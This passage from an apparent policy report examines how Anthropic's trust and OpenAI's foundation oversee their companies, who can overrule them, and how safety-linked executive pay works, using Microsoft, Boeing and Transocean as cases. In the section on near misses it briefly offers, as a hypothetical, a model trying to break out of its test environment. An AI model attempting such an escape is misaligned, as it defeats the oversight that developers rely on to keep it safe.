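Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

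### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that, before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call this power a "kill switch". As loops found, the certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and let them convert its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. The switch must therefore have been in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so outsiders could not check how the switch worked.

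The secrecy worried critics early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the agreement could easily leave the trust powerless in practice, even if nobody who wrote it intended that. If investors with two-thirds of the shares could end the trust, three or four large funds might have been able to do it together, whereas a 95% threshold would have made it very hard for anyone to do so.

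The listing changed who can overrule the trust. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, the founders can do so if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares let them vote on this kind of question, but not on ordinary company business. An outside fund that buys Class A shares to try to end the trust would therefore need the support of the founders and employees.

This protects the trust from impatient investors but leaves it exposed to the people it is supposed to supervise. If the trustees tried to stop a launch, they would most likely be opposing the founders who run the company and the staff who built the model. Letting those two groups overrule the trust is a little like letting a company's managers and accountants dismiss the auditor. Requiring both groups to agree is still a real safeguard, because the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, and employees who shared the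 trustees' fears could refuse.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone else. Directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose, according to KSL. Enforcement would then depend on the directors' own consciences and the courts.

### OpenAI's foundation and its veto

OpenAI's guardian has more direct power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter explain that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block any of the company's "actions relating to safety and security", so it could stop the launch in the Friday example.

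However, the people who hold this veto are not very independent of the company. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation put all of its own directors on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the safety committee. Sam Altman sat on both boards. Most of the people who would have to defend the foundation's mission against the company were therefore also responsible for running the company. As foundation directors, they might have to reconsider a launch date they had approved as company directors.

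The foundation also has money at stake, unlike Anthropic's trustees. It received about 26% of OpenAI's shares in the restructuring and plans to use them to fund charitable work. Its directors don't personally profit from these shares, but if delaying a model cut the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on, say, medical research. A sincere director might count this as a reason to release the model.

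Investors cannot remove the foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. The main outside check comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states and negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. Those conditions may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a share listing.

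| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints most of the board? | The trust | The foundation, which appoints all of it |
| Who can block a release? | Executives and the board | Executives, the board and the foundation's safety committee |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The existing trustees | The foundation's existing directors |
| Who can overrule the guardians? | Founders and employees acting together | No investor, though the attorneys general oversee the foundation |
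| Does the guardian gain when the shares rise? | No | Yes, through its stake of about 26% in 2025 |

On paper, then, OpenAI's guardian can act faster and is harder to remove, and Anthropic's stands further from the business.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and who can sue

Both companies are PBCs. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests, outsiders' interests and the public purpose, but does not say how much weight to give each. Suppose one board postpones a launch for six months at a cost of $5 billion because it fears a cyberattack. Another board launches the same model at once because the model may speed up drug research. Both can say they struck a balance, and the business judgment rule protects both if they were careful and had no conflict of interest.

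PBC status makes the clearest difference when somebody wants to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's board could have turned him down. The law therefore allows a PBC's directors to put the mission first, though it hardly obliges them to.

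The duty is hard to enforce. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that people whom a company harms cannot sue to enforce its public purpose. Only shareholders can, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Plenty of funds own that many, but by suing they would be asking a court to make their own investment less profitable. Judges also defer to boards, and few such cases have reached the courts.

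Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company created the trust because public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders or give them a reason to care about the public.

But the trust has the same weakness. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as a dead man's children, who can sue a bad trustee. Anthropic's has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The lawyers who designed it said that the company could sue, as could groups of stockholders with large enough, long-held stakes. *Amoral Drift* observes that these stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company, but are unlikely to sue lazy ones who let it do something dangerous and profitable.

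OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security, where they must ignore investors' interests altogether, according to Fried and Reiter. They therefore cannot defend a dangerous release by citing profits, but they could still argue that the model was safe enough, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The foundation has the best reason of any shareholder to sue them, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

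Donors to a non-profit have even less power than shareholders. Normally only the non-profit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty, and Delaware does not let donors sue. Musk, who helped to fund OpenAI in its early years and now runs a competitor, tried a different legal approach in 2024. He sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its non-profit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. The verdict in May 2026 did not undo the restructuring, and OpenAI was still a PBC in November. The case concerned OpenAI's past treatment of its founding purpose and did not test whether the foundation would use its veto, or what a court would do if the foundation failed to.

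### How a takeover can end a social mission

Hart and Zingales have a theory of why companies lose their social aims, a process they call "amoral drift". In their account, a founder runs a "clean" company and sells its shares to the public. Most of the buyers would prefer the company to stay clean. A bidder then offers to buy their shares at a higher price, planning to make the company dirtier and more profitable.

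Suppose the company has a billion shares at $100 and the bidder offers $120. The bidder would skip safety tests and do $60 billion of harm to outsiders. A shareholder with 100 shares makes $2,000 by accepting. Her λ, the weight she gives to harm suffered by others, is 0.01. If the takeover depended entirely on her, the harm would count for $600 million in her mind and she would refuse. But if she has only a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the result, it counts for

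60,000,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = $600,

so she sells. If the others reason the same way, the bidder wins, even though any one of them would have refused if the decision had been hers alone.

Even if no bidder appears, a board that fears a takeover can drop the clean policy itself to raise profits. Directors who wrongly think the law obliges them to maximise the share price may do the same. A shareholder vote on policy is less vulnerable, because a shareholder who votes for caution loses money only if that vote decides the result.

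A founder can resist by writing the clean policy into the charter, issuing dual-class shares, or giving control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has done some version of all three. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of general votes and could not elect most of the board. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors also cannot excuse chasing profit by saying the law requires it. If takeovers and confusion about the law were the only causes of drift, Anthropic's mission would be fairly safe.

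### Staff and suppliers with a stake in profits

*Amoral Drift* uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers whose equity gives them a reason to push for profit. Taking votes away from shareholders doesn't restrain them, because their power comes from being able to leave or withhold something the company needs. AI companies depend on a small pool of researchers and on computing from a few very large firms, so both groups can do a lot of damage to these companies.

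An engineer with $10 million in unvested shares would lose $300,000 if a safety delay lowered the share price by 3%. He would give up no vote by leaving, and a competitor would hire him next week. One such departure would be a nuisance, but if several hundred engineers quit, the company could have little left to sell.

Suppliers can have several kinds of leverage at once. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. In November 2026 Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion worth, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google and Broadcom do not need votes to make their wishes known, and a long pause in training would worry a company that is owed rent, has lent money and owns shares.

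Equity may influence what employees want less than the theory implies. Google's staff also owned shares in 2018, when their protests led the company to give up weapons work. Researchers who joined a lab because of its mission may resist a reckless launch more strongly than its directors do. Suppliers can also gain from caution, since an accident could lead to laws that reduce demand for their chips. Employees and suppliers have power, but whether they use it to support caution may vary from one dispute to the next.

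### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 is the best test of these ideas so far. The directors of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and Microsoft and other investors owned stakes in it but could not vote the directors out. OpenAI had told investors to regard any investment "in the spirit of a donation", and had capped its early backers' profits at 100 times their investment. The same cap on Microsoft's $13 billion would have allowed $1.3 trillion in profit, which is too high a limit to weaken any investor's interest in profit.

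In November the directors fired Altman. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, and according to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently part of the reason. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Within days the board gave in and Altman returned. Most of the directors who had fired him left, and their replacements were mainly senior figures from government and the technology industry.

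Hart and Zingales's explanation fits OpenAI poorly, because the company had almost perfect protection against the dangers in their model and its board still lost in less than a week. Nobody made a takeover bid, no shareholder vote threatened the directors, and they did not think they had a duty to maximise profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said afterwards that the non-profit's mission came first.

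The superstakeholder theory fits much better, because employees and a supplier that was also an investor defeated the board without casting a vote. Many of the employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

But money may not have been their main motive. The board had removed a popular leader without warning and given the staff almost no explanation. People with no shares might have rebelled too, and some probably signed because their colleagues had. A cleaner test would be for a board to publish its evidence of a specific danger, keep the chief executive and order a three-month delay, which the staff might have accepted.

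The crisis also showed that it is not enough to judge guardians by their legal powers, as people usually do. OpenAI's legal documents allowed the directors to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only about five days. A director who may need to block a launch should know in advance who could run the company if the executives left, how many staff would follow them, and whether a supplier could cut off computing or hire the whole team. OpenAI's present safety committee has strong formal powers, but a walkout could defeat it in the same way.

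### The opposite worry, that guardians do too much

Most critics expect guardians to be too timid, because they gain nothing from a fight and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter, whose main example is an ice cream company, agree this can happen but worry more than most about the opposite. Guardians who answer to nobody and lose nothing when the company does badly may pick fights that ruin investors and damage the mission.

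When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the brand independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and "social mission". For about two decades, the two settled disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever lost billions in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and its chief executive resigned.

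The directors had said that selling the ice cream in Israel conflicted with their mission. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and the company may have become less safe because several of its most safety-minded researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic's kill switch, because guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will be more careful about starting such fights.

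Two failures are weak evidence for this argument. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, too few to work out a meaningful failure rate. The ice cream directors also went about 20 years without a public disaster, and any good they did in private would not have made the news. Unilever's losses were not all their fault either. Its shares also fell in January 2022 because investors hated its attempt to buy a drug company's consumer business for £50 billion.

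Harm at OpenAI is even harder to establish. Its investors came close to a huge loss but avoided it, and a funding round in October 2024 valued the company at $157 billion, nearly twice its valuation before the crisis. Nobody knows what the company would have done under another chief executive, so it is unclear whether it became less safe.

In both cases the guardians also lost because somebody could overpower them. Unilever found a way around the Ben & Jerry's directors, and the staff and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to retreat. The same facts could also mean that the guardians had too little power to finish what they started. A kill switch would discourage rash fights but also some worth having, because the trustees would have to consider before every objection whether they might lose their positions over it.

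A larger body of evidence is more encouraging. Non-profit foundations control many companies in Europe, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Amoral Drift* summarises research finding that such companies are fairly profitable and seem to benefit society. They do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but feel like owners of the business. OpenAI lacks that distance because its boards overlap. Anthropic's trustees may struggle to feel like owners because they serve one-year terms, and two of the original five had left by early 2025 without being replaced. The comparison is loose, since a brewer or drug maker rarely has to decide whether its next product could cause a catastrophe.

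Fried and Reiter have a good point about method. A guardian who takes a drastic step without warning, and without preparing for the reaction, can lose both the argument and the job. OpenAI's foundation can now block one release without firing anybody, a far milder step than its predecessors took in 2023. Anthropic's trustees still have only the drastic option of replacing directors. Before the listing, they had to be restrained because investors held the kill switch. Now they have to be restrained because they need to keep enough of the founders or the staff on their side.

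## Adding safety targets to executive bonuses

Mission guardians intervene rarely, and mostly in large decisions. A board can also influence smaller decisions by making part of each executive's bonus depend on safety. This requires no change to the company's charter, and outsiders can usually see in the proxy statement what the board rewarded.

Whether a bonus tied to safety targets is effective depends on its design. The board has to choose what to measure, how much money to attach to it, whether missing a target reduces or cancels the bonus, and who judges the results.

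### What to measure

The public cares most about serious accidents, but they are too rare to show whether an executive was careful. Suppose a careful AI company has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. The careless company has an 86% chance of getting through five years without a serious accident, in which case its executives will collect the full safety bonus every year.

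Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, happen more often than harmful incidents. One example is a model trying to break out of its test environment and failing. If the board pays executives for having few near misses, staff may stop reporting them, and if it pays for having many, trivial reports will pile up. A better target is how quickly the company investigates and fixes what people report, as long as the board also asks why when reports become rare.

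Completed tests are the best bonus target for most safety promises, because executives control whether the tests happen and outsiders can confirm that they did. If a company has promised four weeks of outside testing before each release, the board can withhold the bonus if testers get less time. But a company can complete a test and still do it badly. An outside audit's findings are a better guide to quality, though executives may choose a lenient auditor or show it only the best-run parts of the company.

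### How a target draws effort away from other work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to favour one task over another, so she may well divide her time as the employer asks. If the employer pays extra for one task, she forgoes some of that extra pay whenever she works on the others. If the neglected work is important enough, the employer does better to pay no bonus, even if it can measure one task perfectly. For example, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may raise the scores but make the pupils less curious.

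The same thing could happen in an AI company's testing team. Suppose the team has 100 working days before a release. It can run standard tests, which take a day each and give a clear result, or it can search for dangers nobody has thought of, which may leave it with nothing to show the board. At first it spends 50 days on each kind of work. The board then offers a bonus for every standard test completed.

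| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent on standard tests | 50 | 90 |
| Days spent looking for unknown dangers | 50 | 10 |
| Cut in the chance of an accident from standard tests | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Cut in the chance of an accident from the open search | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Total cut | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |

The team completes 80% more tests and removes less of the danger, because the most useful standard tests were already among the first 50.

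Holmström and Milgrom suggest having one person do the measurable tasks for a bonus and another do the rest for a fixed salary. An AI company could keep the people who search for unknown dangers out of its bonus scheme. They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. For most AI executives the strongest competing reward comes from the share price, so this is a reason to give them less equity, either alongside a safety bonus or instead of one.

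### How much money to attach

For the invented chief executive from earlier, a delay costs $15 million and an accident $250 million, which gives a break-even of 6 percentage points. Suppose the board now offers her $1.5 million for completing the outside tests. The delay costs her $13.5 million after the bonus, and her break-even is

13.5 ÷ 250 = 0.054,

or 5.4 points. She is still far from the public's break-even of 0.6.

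The bonus would have even less effect if the board paid it for a year without accidents. An accident would then cost her $251.5 million, and her break-even would be 5.96 points. Tying the bonus to the tests works better because she is certain to collect it if she waits, while the tests change her chance of losing a no-accident bonus by only a few points.

| Bonus for completing the tests | Cost of the delay to her, after the bonus | Break-even risk reduction |
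|---|---|---|
| None | $15m | 6 points |
| $1.5m | $13.5m | 5.4 points |
| $5m | $10m | 4 points |
| $10m | $5m | 2 points |
| $13.5m | $1.5m | 0.6 points |

In the original example, the tests cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, so she would need a bonus of more than $10 million to gain financially from waiting. A company worth $100 billion could easily afford that, but the tests would save its shareholders only $1 billion on average, and the delay would cost them $3 billion. So a board that cares only about shareholders has no reason to offer such a bonus. Directors are more likely to offer one if they already want to keep the promise, perhaps because the company is a public benefit corporation.

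A small bonus can still change a decision when little money is at stake. If an extra week of testing lowers the share price by only 0.3%, the chief executive loses $1.5 million, which the bonus covers. Bonuses also matter more to people who own fewer shares. For a product manager with $10 million of shares, a safety bonus of $300,000 would cover the whole cost of the original delay. A board may therefore get more for its money by paying safety bonuses to the managers who prepare a release than to the founder who approves it.

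### Whether a failure trims the bonus or cancels it

Suppose the $1.5 million is part of a $5 million annual bonus. If the chief executive forfeits only that part by skipping the tests, she loses $1.5 million. If she forfeits the whole bonus, she loses $5 million and her break-even falls to 4 points, without the board spending any more money.

A harsher penalty gives staff more reason to hide a failure and makes directors more reluctant to declare one. If the penalty is losing the whole bonus, an executive who fails in January also has no bonus left to protect for the rest of the year. Cancelling the bonus is therefore best kept for clear-cut acts, such as releasing a model before testers have finished, while reducing it suits results that vary by degree, such as how fast the company fixes faults.

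The drilling company Transocean withheld its executives' bonuses for 2009 after four workers died. In April 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. Transocean still paid its executives about two-thirds of the safety part of their bonuses for that year. In its proxy statement, it acknowledged the deaths but called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our company's history", as measured by the bonus formula.

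Safety counted for a quarter of the bonus formula, measured by the rate of recorded injuries and a score for how severe incidents could have been. An injury rate counts a death and a badly cut hand as one incident each. If a company's injuries fall from 200 to 150 in a year and 11 of the 150 are deaths, its injury rate still falls by a quarter. The rate is also a poor guide to whether a well will blow out, because gloves and handrails can prevent injuries but don't control the pressure inside the well. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

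An AI company could repeat Transocean's mistake by paying executives to reduce the number of harmful answers its models give per million conversations. An insult would then count as much as working instructions for a biological weapon.

### Who decides the score

The people who know most about a company's safety usually work for the executives whose bonuses are at stake. The compensation committee is more independent, but it depends heavily on what those executives tell it. An outside assessor can help if the committee hires it and receives its report directly. Publishing the report would let shareholders judge whether the executives' safety score was fair.

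Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit embedded evaluators, who could confirm whether the promised tests took place. But tying executives' pay to the evaluators' findings would give executives a new reason to limit what the evaluators could see. A board could reduce this problem by treating any refusal of access as a failed target.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft has published unusually detailed results for a bonus tied to a safety target. The target covers cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI companies' promises to protect their models from theft but not with most of their other promises.

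Microsoft adopted the target after hackers linked to China broke into its email service in 2023 and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the board linked the attack to a corporate culture that put speed to market and new features ahead of security. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded in a memo to staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*, that anyone who had to choose between security and another priority should "do security", even if it delayed new features. He added that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security milestones.

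In June 2024, Microsoft's president told Congress that one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity alone (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). The compensation committee would assess this using both figures and its own judgement, and an outside assessor would report directly to the committee and to Nadella. Security would also become part of every employee's performance review.

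Security accounts for one-third of the individual part of the bonus. For Nadella, the individual part makes up 30% of the cash bonus, so security counts for 10%. For the other top executives, it counts for about 17%. The following figures, from the proxy statement Microsoft published in 2025, show what Nadella would have received for meeting every target exactly.

| Part of Nadella's pay, fiscal 2025 | Amount at target | What it depends on |
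|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5m | Staying in the job |
| Bonus for security | $0.75m | The directors' assessment |
| Bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5m | The directors' assessment |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25m | Revenue and operating income |
| Share award | $50m | Revenue growth, and returns compared with other large companies |

The security part can pay at most $1.5 million, which is double its target and the same as the safety bonus in the invented company. A 3% fall in Microsoft's share price would reduce the value of the $50 million share award by the same amount. Growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which includes much of the company's AI business, counts for 35% of that award's performance measures.

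The security target took effect in July 2024, too late for the fiscal year in which the government published its findings. Under the old formula, Nadella's cash bonus for that year came to $10.66 million, with his individual performance scored at 151.67% of target. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) credits him with "reaffirming security as the top priority". The formula therefore did not penalise him for the failure. His bonus was reduced because he asked the board to depart from the formula, as the compensation committee explained in a letter quoted by Pringle (2024) in *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay*.

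The board paid him a bonus of $5.2 million, less than half of what he had earned. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, because his share awards were worth $71.2 million, up from $39.2 million the year before. The bonus reduction left his total pay about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The four other executives in the pay table got their bonuses in full.

For fiscal 2025, the first year of the security target, the directors scored Nadella at 140% for security, which earned him $1.05 million. Their reasons were mostly about effort. He had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the company's main security programme, helped more than 700 rural hospitals and launched a security programme for European governments. The directors also cited "quantifiable progress" in areas such as threat detection, but gave no figures for that progress alongside the score.

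Security was the lowest of his three individual scores, but a higher score for culture kept his average at 151.67%, the same as the year before. His cash bonus was $9.6 million, and his total pay rose to $96.5 million, according to Windows Central.

A few weeks after that fiscal year ended, hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. An annual score can easily fail to reflect a weakness that exists in one year and causes harm in the next.

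The security target may still have done some good. Managers could see from it that the board was watching, and employees whose decisions never reach Nadella got the same message from their reviews. But Microsoft started its security programme in November 2023, before it changed anyone's bonus, and it was also under pressure from Congress and government customers, so its record cannot show how much the bonus added.

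Nadella's total pay for fiscal 2026 was $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before. Shareholders will vote on it on 8 December. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes part of the fall in pay to his cash bonus, which was lower because revenue from Xbox content dropped 5%.

The bonus has no separate category for AI model safety. In fiscal 2025, the directors listed responsible AI under culture, alongside server recycling and access to clean water.

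### Boeing's larger safety share

Boeing tied much more of its annual bonuses to safety and quality after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. In its commercial aircraft division, financial results had determined 75% of the bonus, and operational goals, including safety and quality, the other 25%. Boeing raised the operational share to 60% and based all of it on safety and quality. In its defence and services divisions, it kept the financial share at 75% but based the other 25% entirely on safety and quality.

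A 60% share is hard for a manager to ignore. Boeing applied the change to ordinary salaried staff as well as executives, which makes sense for a manufacturer because a mechanic or factory manager is more likely than the chief executive to notice a missing bolt. Including more staff also makes the choice of measure more important. If Boeing rewarded a factory for spending fewer hours on repairs, the factory could earn the reward either by building its aircraft properly the first time or by leaving more faults unrepaired.

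Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new bonuses made Boeing's aircraft safer. The US aviation regulator limited production of the 737 MAX and increased its inspections at about the same time, and Boeing replaced its chief executive that summer. Any of these changes could have improved quality without the bonuses. The earlier bonus plan is more informative, because safety and quality already counted towards bonuses when Boeing delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold its panel in place.

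### What research finds about such bonuses

Most of the research covers bonuses for environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which range from pollution to diversity and workplace safety. The more favourable studies find that companies improve in the areas they reward. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) examined large US companies between 2004 and 2013. The share of these companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals rose from 12% to 37% over that period. After adopting such goals, companies reduced their emissions, produced more environmental inventions and rose in market value.

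Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied more than 4,000 companies in 21 countries. They found that companies improved on important ESG measures after tying executive pay to them, but their financial results did not improve. Companies were more likely to tie pay to ESG measures when institutional investors pressed for it.

Neither study proves that the bonuses caused the improvements. A board that has decided to cut pollution might change the bonus plan and buy cleaner equipment in the same year. Cuts in emissions are also much easier to reward than cuts in catastrophic risk, because a factory can measure its emissions every day and see the effect of a new filter within weeks. An AI company has no comparable way to measure the chance that somebody will use its model to make a weapon.

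Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), two legal scholars, are much more sceptical. They read the pay disclosures of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and found that slightly more than half used ESG goals in the chief executive's pay. Where companies disclosed the weight, it was usually a few percent of total pay. Most of the goals covered a narrow part of what employees, customers or neighbours care about, so they expect the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described to make some of these groups worse off. They also found that, in nearly every case, it was difficult or impossible for an outsider to tell whether the goal gave the executive a real incentive or just extra money.

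The results of such bonuses support that suspicion. Badawi and Bartlett, also legal scholars, found that only 2% of large US companies with ESG targets reported missing all of them, while 22% reported missing all of their financial targets. Easy targets and generous scoring are more natural explanations for this gap than executives working harder on ESG. Nadella's scores fit the pattern, since in fiscal 2024 and 2025 he beat the target in every category that the directors judged themselves.

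There is less research on injuries, and most of it concerns bonuses for ordinary workers. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed this research in 2012 and found six studies of safety incentive schemes. Two examined whether the schemes discouraged workers from reporting injuries, and neither found a link. The experts the office interviewed disagreed, warning that when a whole team loses its bonus over one injury, workers may hide their own injuries to protect their colleagues' money. The worry applies to executives too, because they can discourage reporting throughout a company.

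A financial penalty can also change how people think about a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. An executive who would lose $1.5 million for breaking a safety promise might similarly come to see the money as the price of breaking it. Executives may not respond as the parents did, but a board can guard against this risk by treating a broken promise as misconduct as well as a missed target.

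### What companies reward when they put AI into bonus plans

Few companies have put AI into their bonus plans so far. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review by the pay consultants Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements that US companies filed in 2026. Only 58 companies, or about 2%, took AI into account in executives' incentive pay. Of these, 12% had a specific AI measure, 60% included AI in a broader goal such as modernising the business, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

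Most of the 58 companies reward adopting AI, building the skills to use it or reorganising work around it. One industrial company replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption worth roughly 5%. ESG goals often include workplace safety, although Haggerty does not list this company's goals.

A few plans include governance goals. One financial company rewards progress on AI governance as well as adoption, and another organisation gives one executive the goal of writing guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. These are sensible goals for companies that use AI, but they would not require a developer to test a dangerous model or delay its release.

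Adoption targets also have the weakness that Holmström and Milgrom identified. Haggerty warns that a company may reward executives for rolling out tools that employees hardly use. Such targets could also make large customers less likely to ask for a developer's safety record, because an executive who earns a bonus for getting AI into every department this year has a reason not to delay the rollout to check it.

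## Making pay depend on what happens years later

An annual bonus can reward only what the directors know by the end of the year, but much of the harm from a bad decision may come later. Shares have the same weakness if an executive can sell them before the harm appears.

The chief executive of the invented company breaks even on a delay that cuts the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points, provided she still owns all her shares when the accident happens. Suppose she can sell half of them first. The delay still costs her $15 million, since it lowers the price of the shares she sells as well as those she keeps. But the accident now costs her only $125 million, so her break-even is

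15 ÷ 125 = 0.12,

or 12 points.

| Shares she sells before the accident | Cost of the delay to her | Cost of the accident to her | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15m | $250m | 6 points |
| Half | $15m | $125m | 12 points |
| Nine-tenths | $15m | $25m | 60 points |
| All | $15m | $0 | No reduction is large enough |

Shareholders who keep their shares still break even at 6 points, so letting the executive sell early creates an agency problem that this company did not have before. Requiring her to hold her shares until the danger has had time to appear returns her break-even point to 6.

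Such a rule may work even better if the market overreacts to delays. Suppose the share price drops 3% when a delay is announced but is only 1% lower once the model is out. An executive who can't sell for years loses $5 million instead of $15 million, and her break-even falls to 2 points.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

Of the bank chiefs in the study described earlier, those of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers held the two largest stakes in their banks, and each lost more than $900 million on paper when his bank collapsed. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks to take risks, since nobody would knowingly gamble away such a fortune. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) estimates, in 2009 dollars, how much money the top five executives at each bank had taken out before the collapse.

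| Top five executives together | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | over $300m | over $150m |
| Cash from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | about $1.1bn | about $850m |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4bn | about $1bn |

Each team sold more shares during those years than it still held at the end. Neither bank took back any bonuses, although the good results behind them had since reversed. Someone who bought Bear Stearns shares in January 2000 and kept them until the bank's emergency sale in 2008 had about a quarter of the money left, ignoring dividends. The bank's executives took out about $600 million more than their holdings had been worth at the start, though they also received new awards along the way.

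The executives would have made far more if the banks had survived. James Cayne of Bear Stearns got $61 million for shares that 14 months earlier had been worth $963 million. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives may have failed to recognise the risks. They argue that people who can cash out on short-term results have a reason to accept a larger chance of disaster later, and that the executives' losses do not prove otherwise. A holding rule would have removed that reason, but it would not have corrected a sincere belief that the banks' investments were safe.

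### Longer vesting and holding periods

A board can defer pay by lengthening the vesting period. Suppose an executive receives 100,000 RSUs every year, and each award vests in equal yearly parts. Once the scheme has run for a full vesting period, 100,000 shares vest each year, however long that period is. But a longer period leaves more shares unvested. Just after each year's shares vest, she is still waiting for 150,000 under four-year vesting and 350,000 under eight-year vesting, so an accident costs her more under the longer schedule.

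Longer vesting also makes it more expensive to resign. An executive who wants to leave in protest at a broken safety promise would forfeit 350,000 shares instead of 150,000. A rival that badly wants to hire her can undo the scheme by replacing whatever she forfeits. People also tend to value pay less when they have to wait for it, so executives may ask for more.

A holding period makes an executive wait before selling shares that she already owns, so she does not lose them by resigning. It works best if it continues after she leaves, because otherwise she could retire soon after a risky launch and sell everything. Many large British companies make departing directors keep a minimum number of shares for two years. A holding period fails if the executive can buy a contract that pays her when the share price falls, so the board has to ban those contracts. Having to hold shares after she leaves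 also exposes her to her successor's mistakes, which she cannot prevent.

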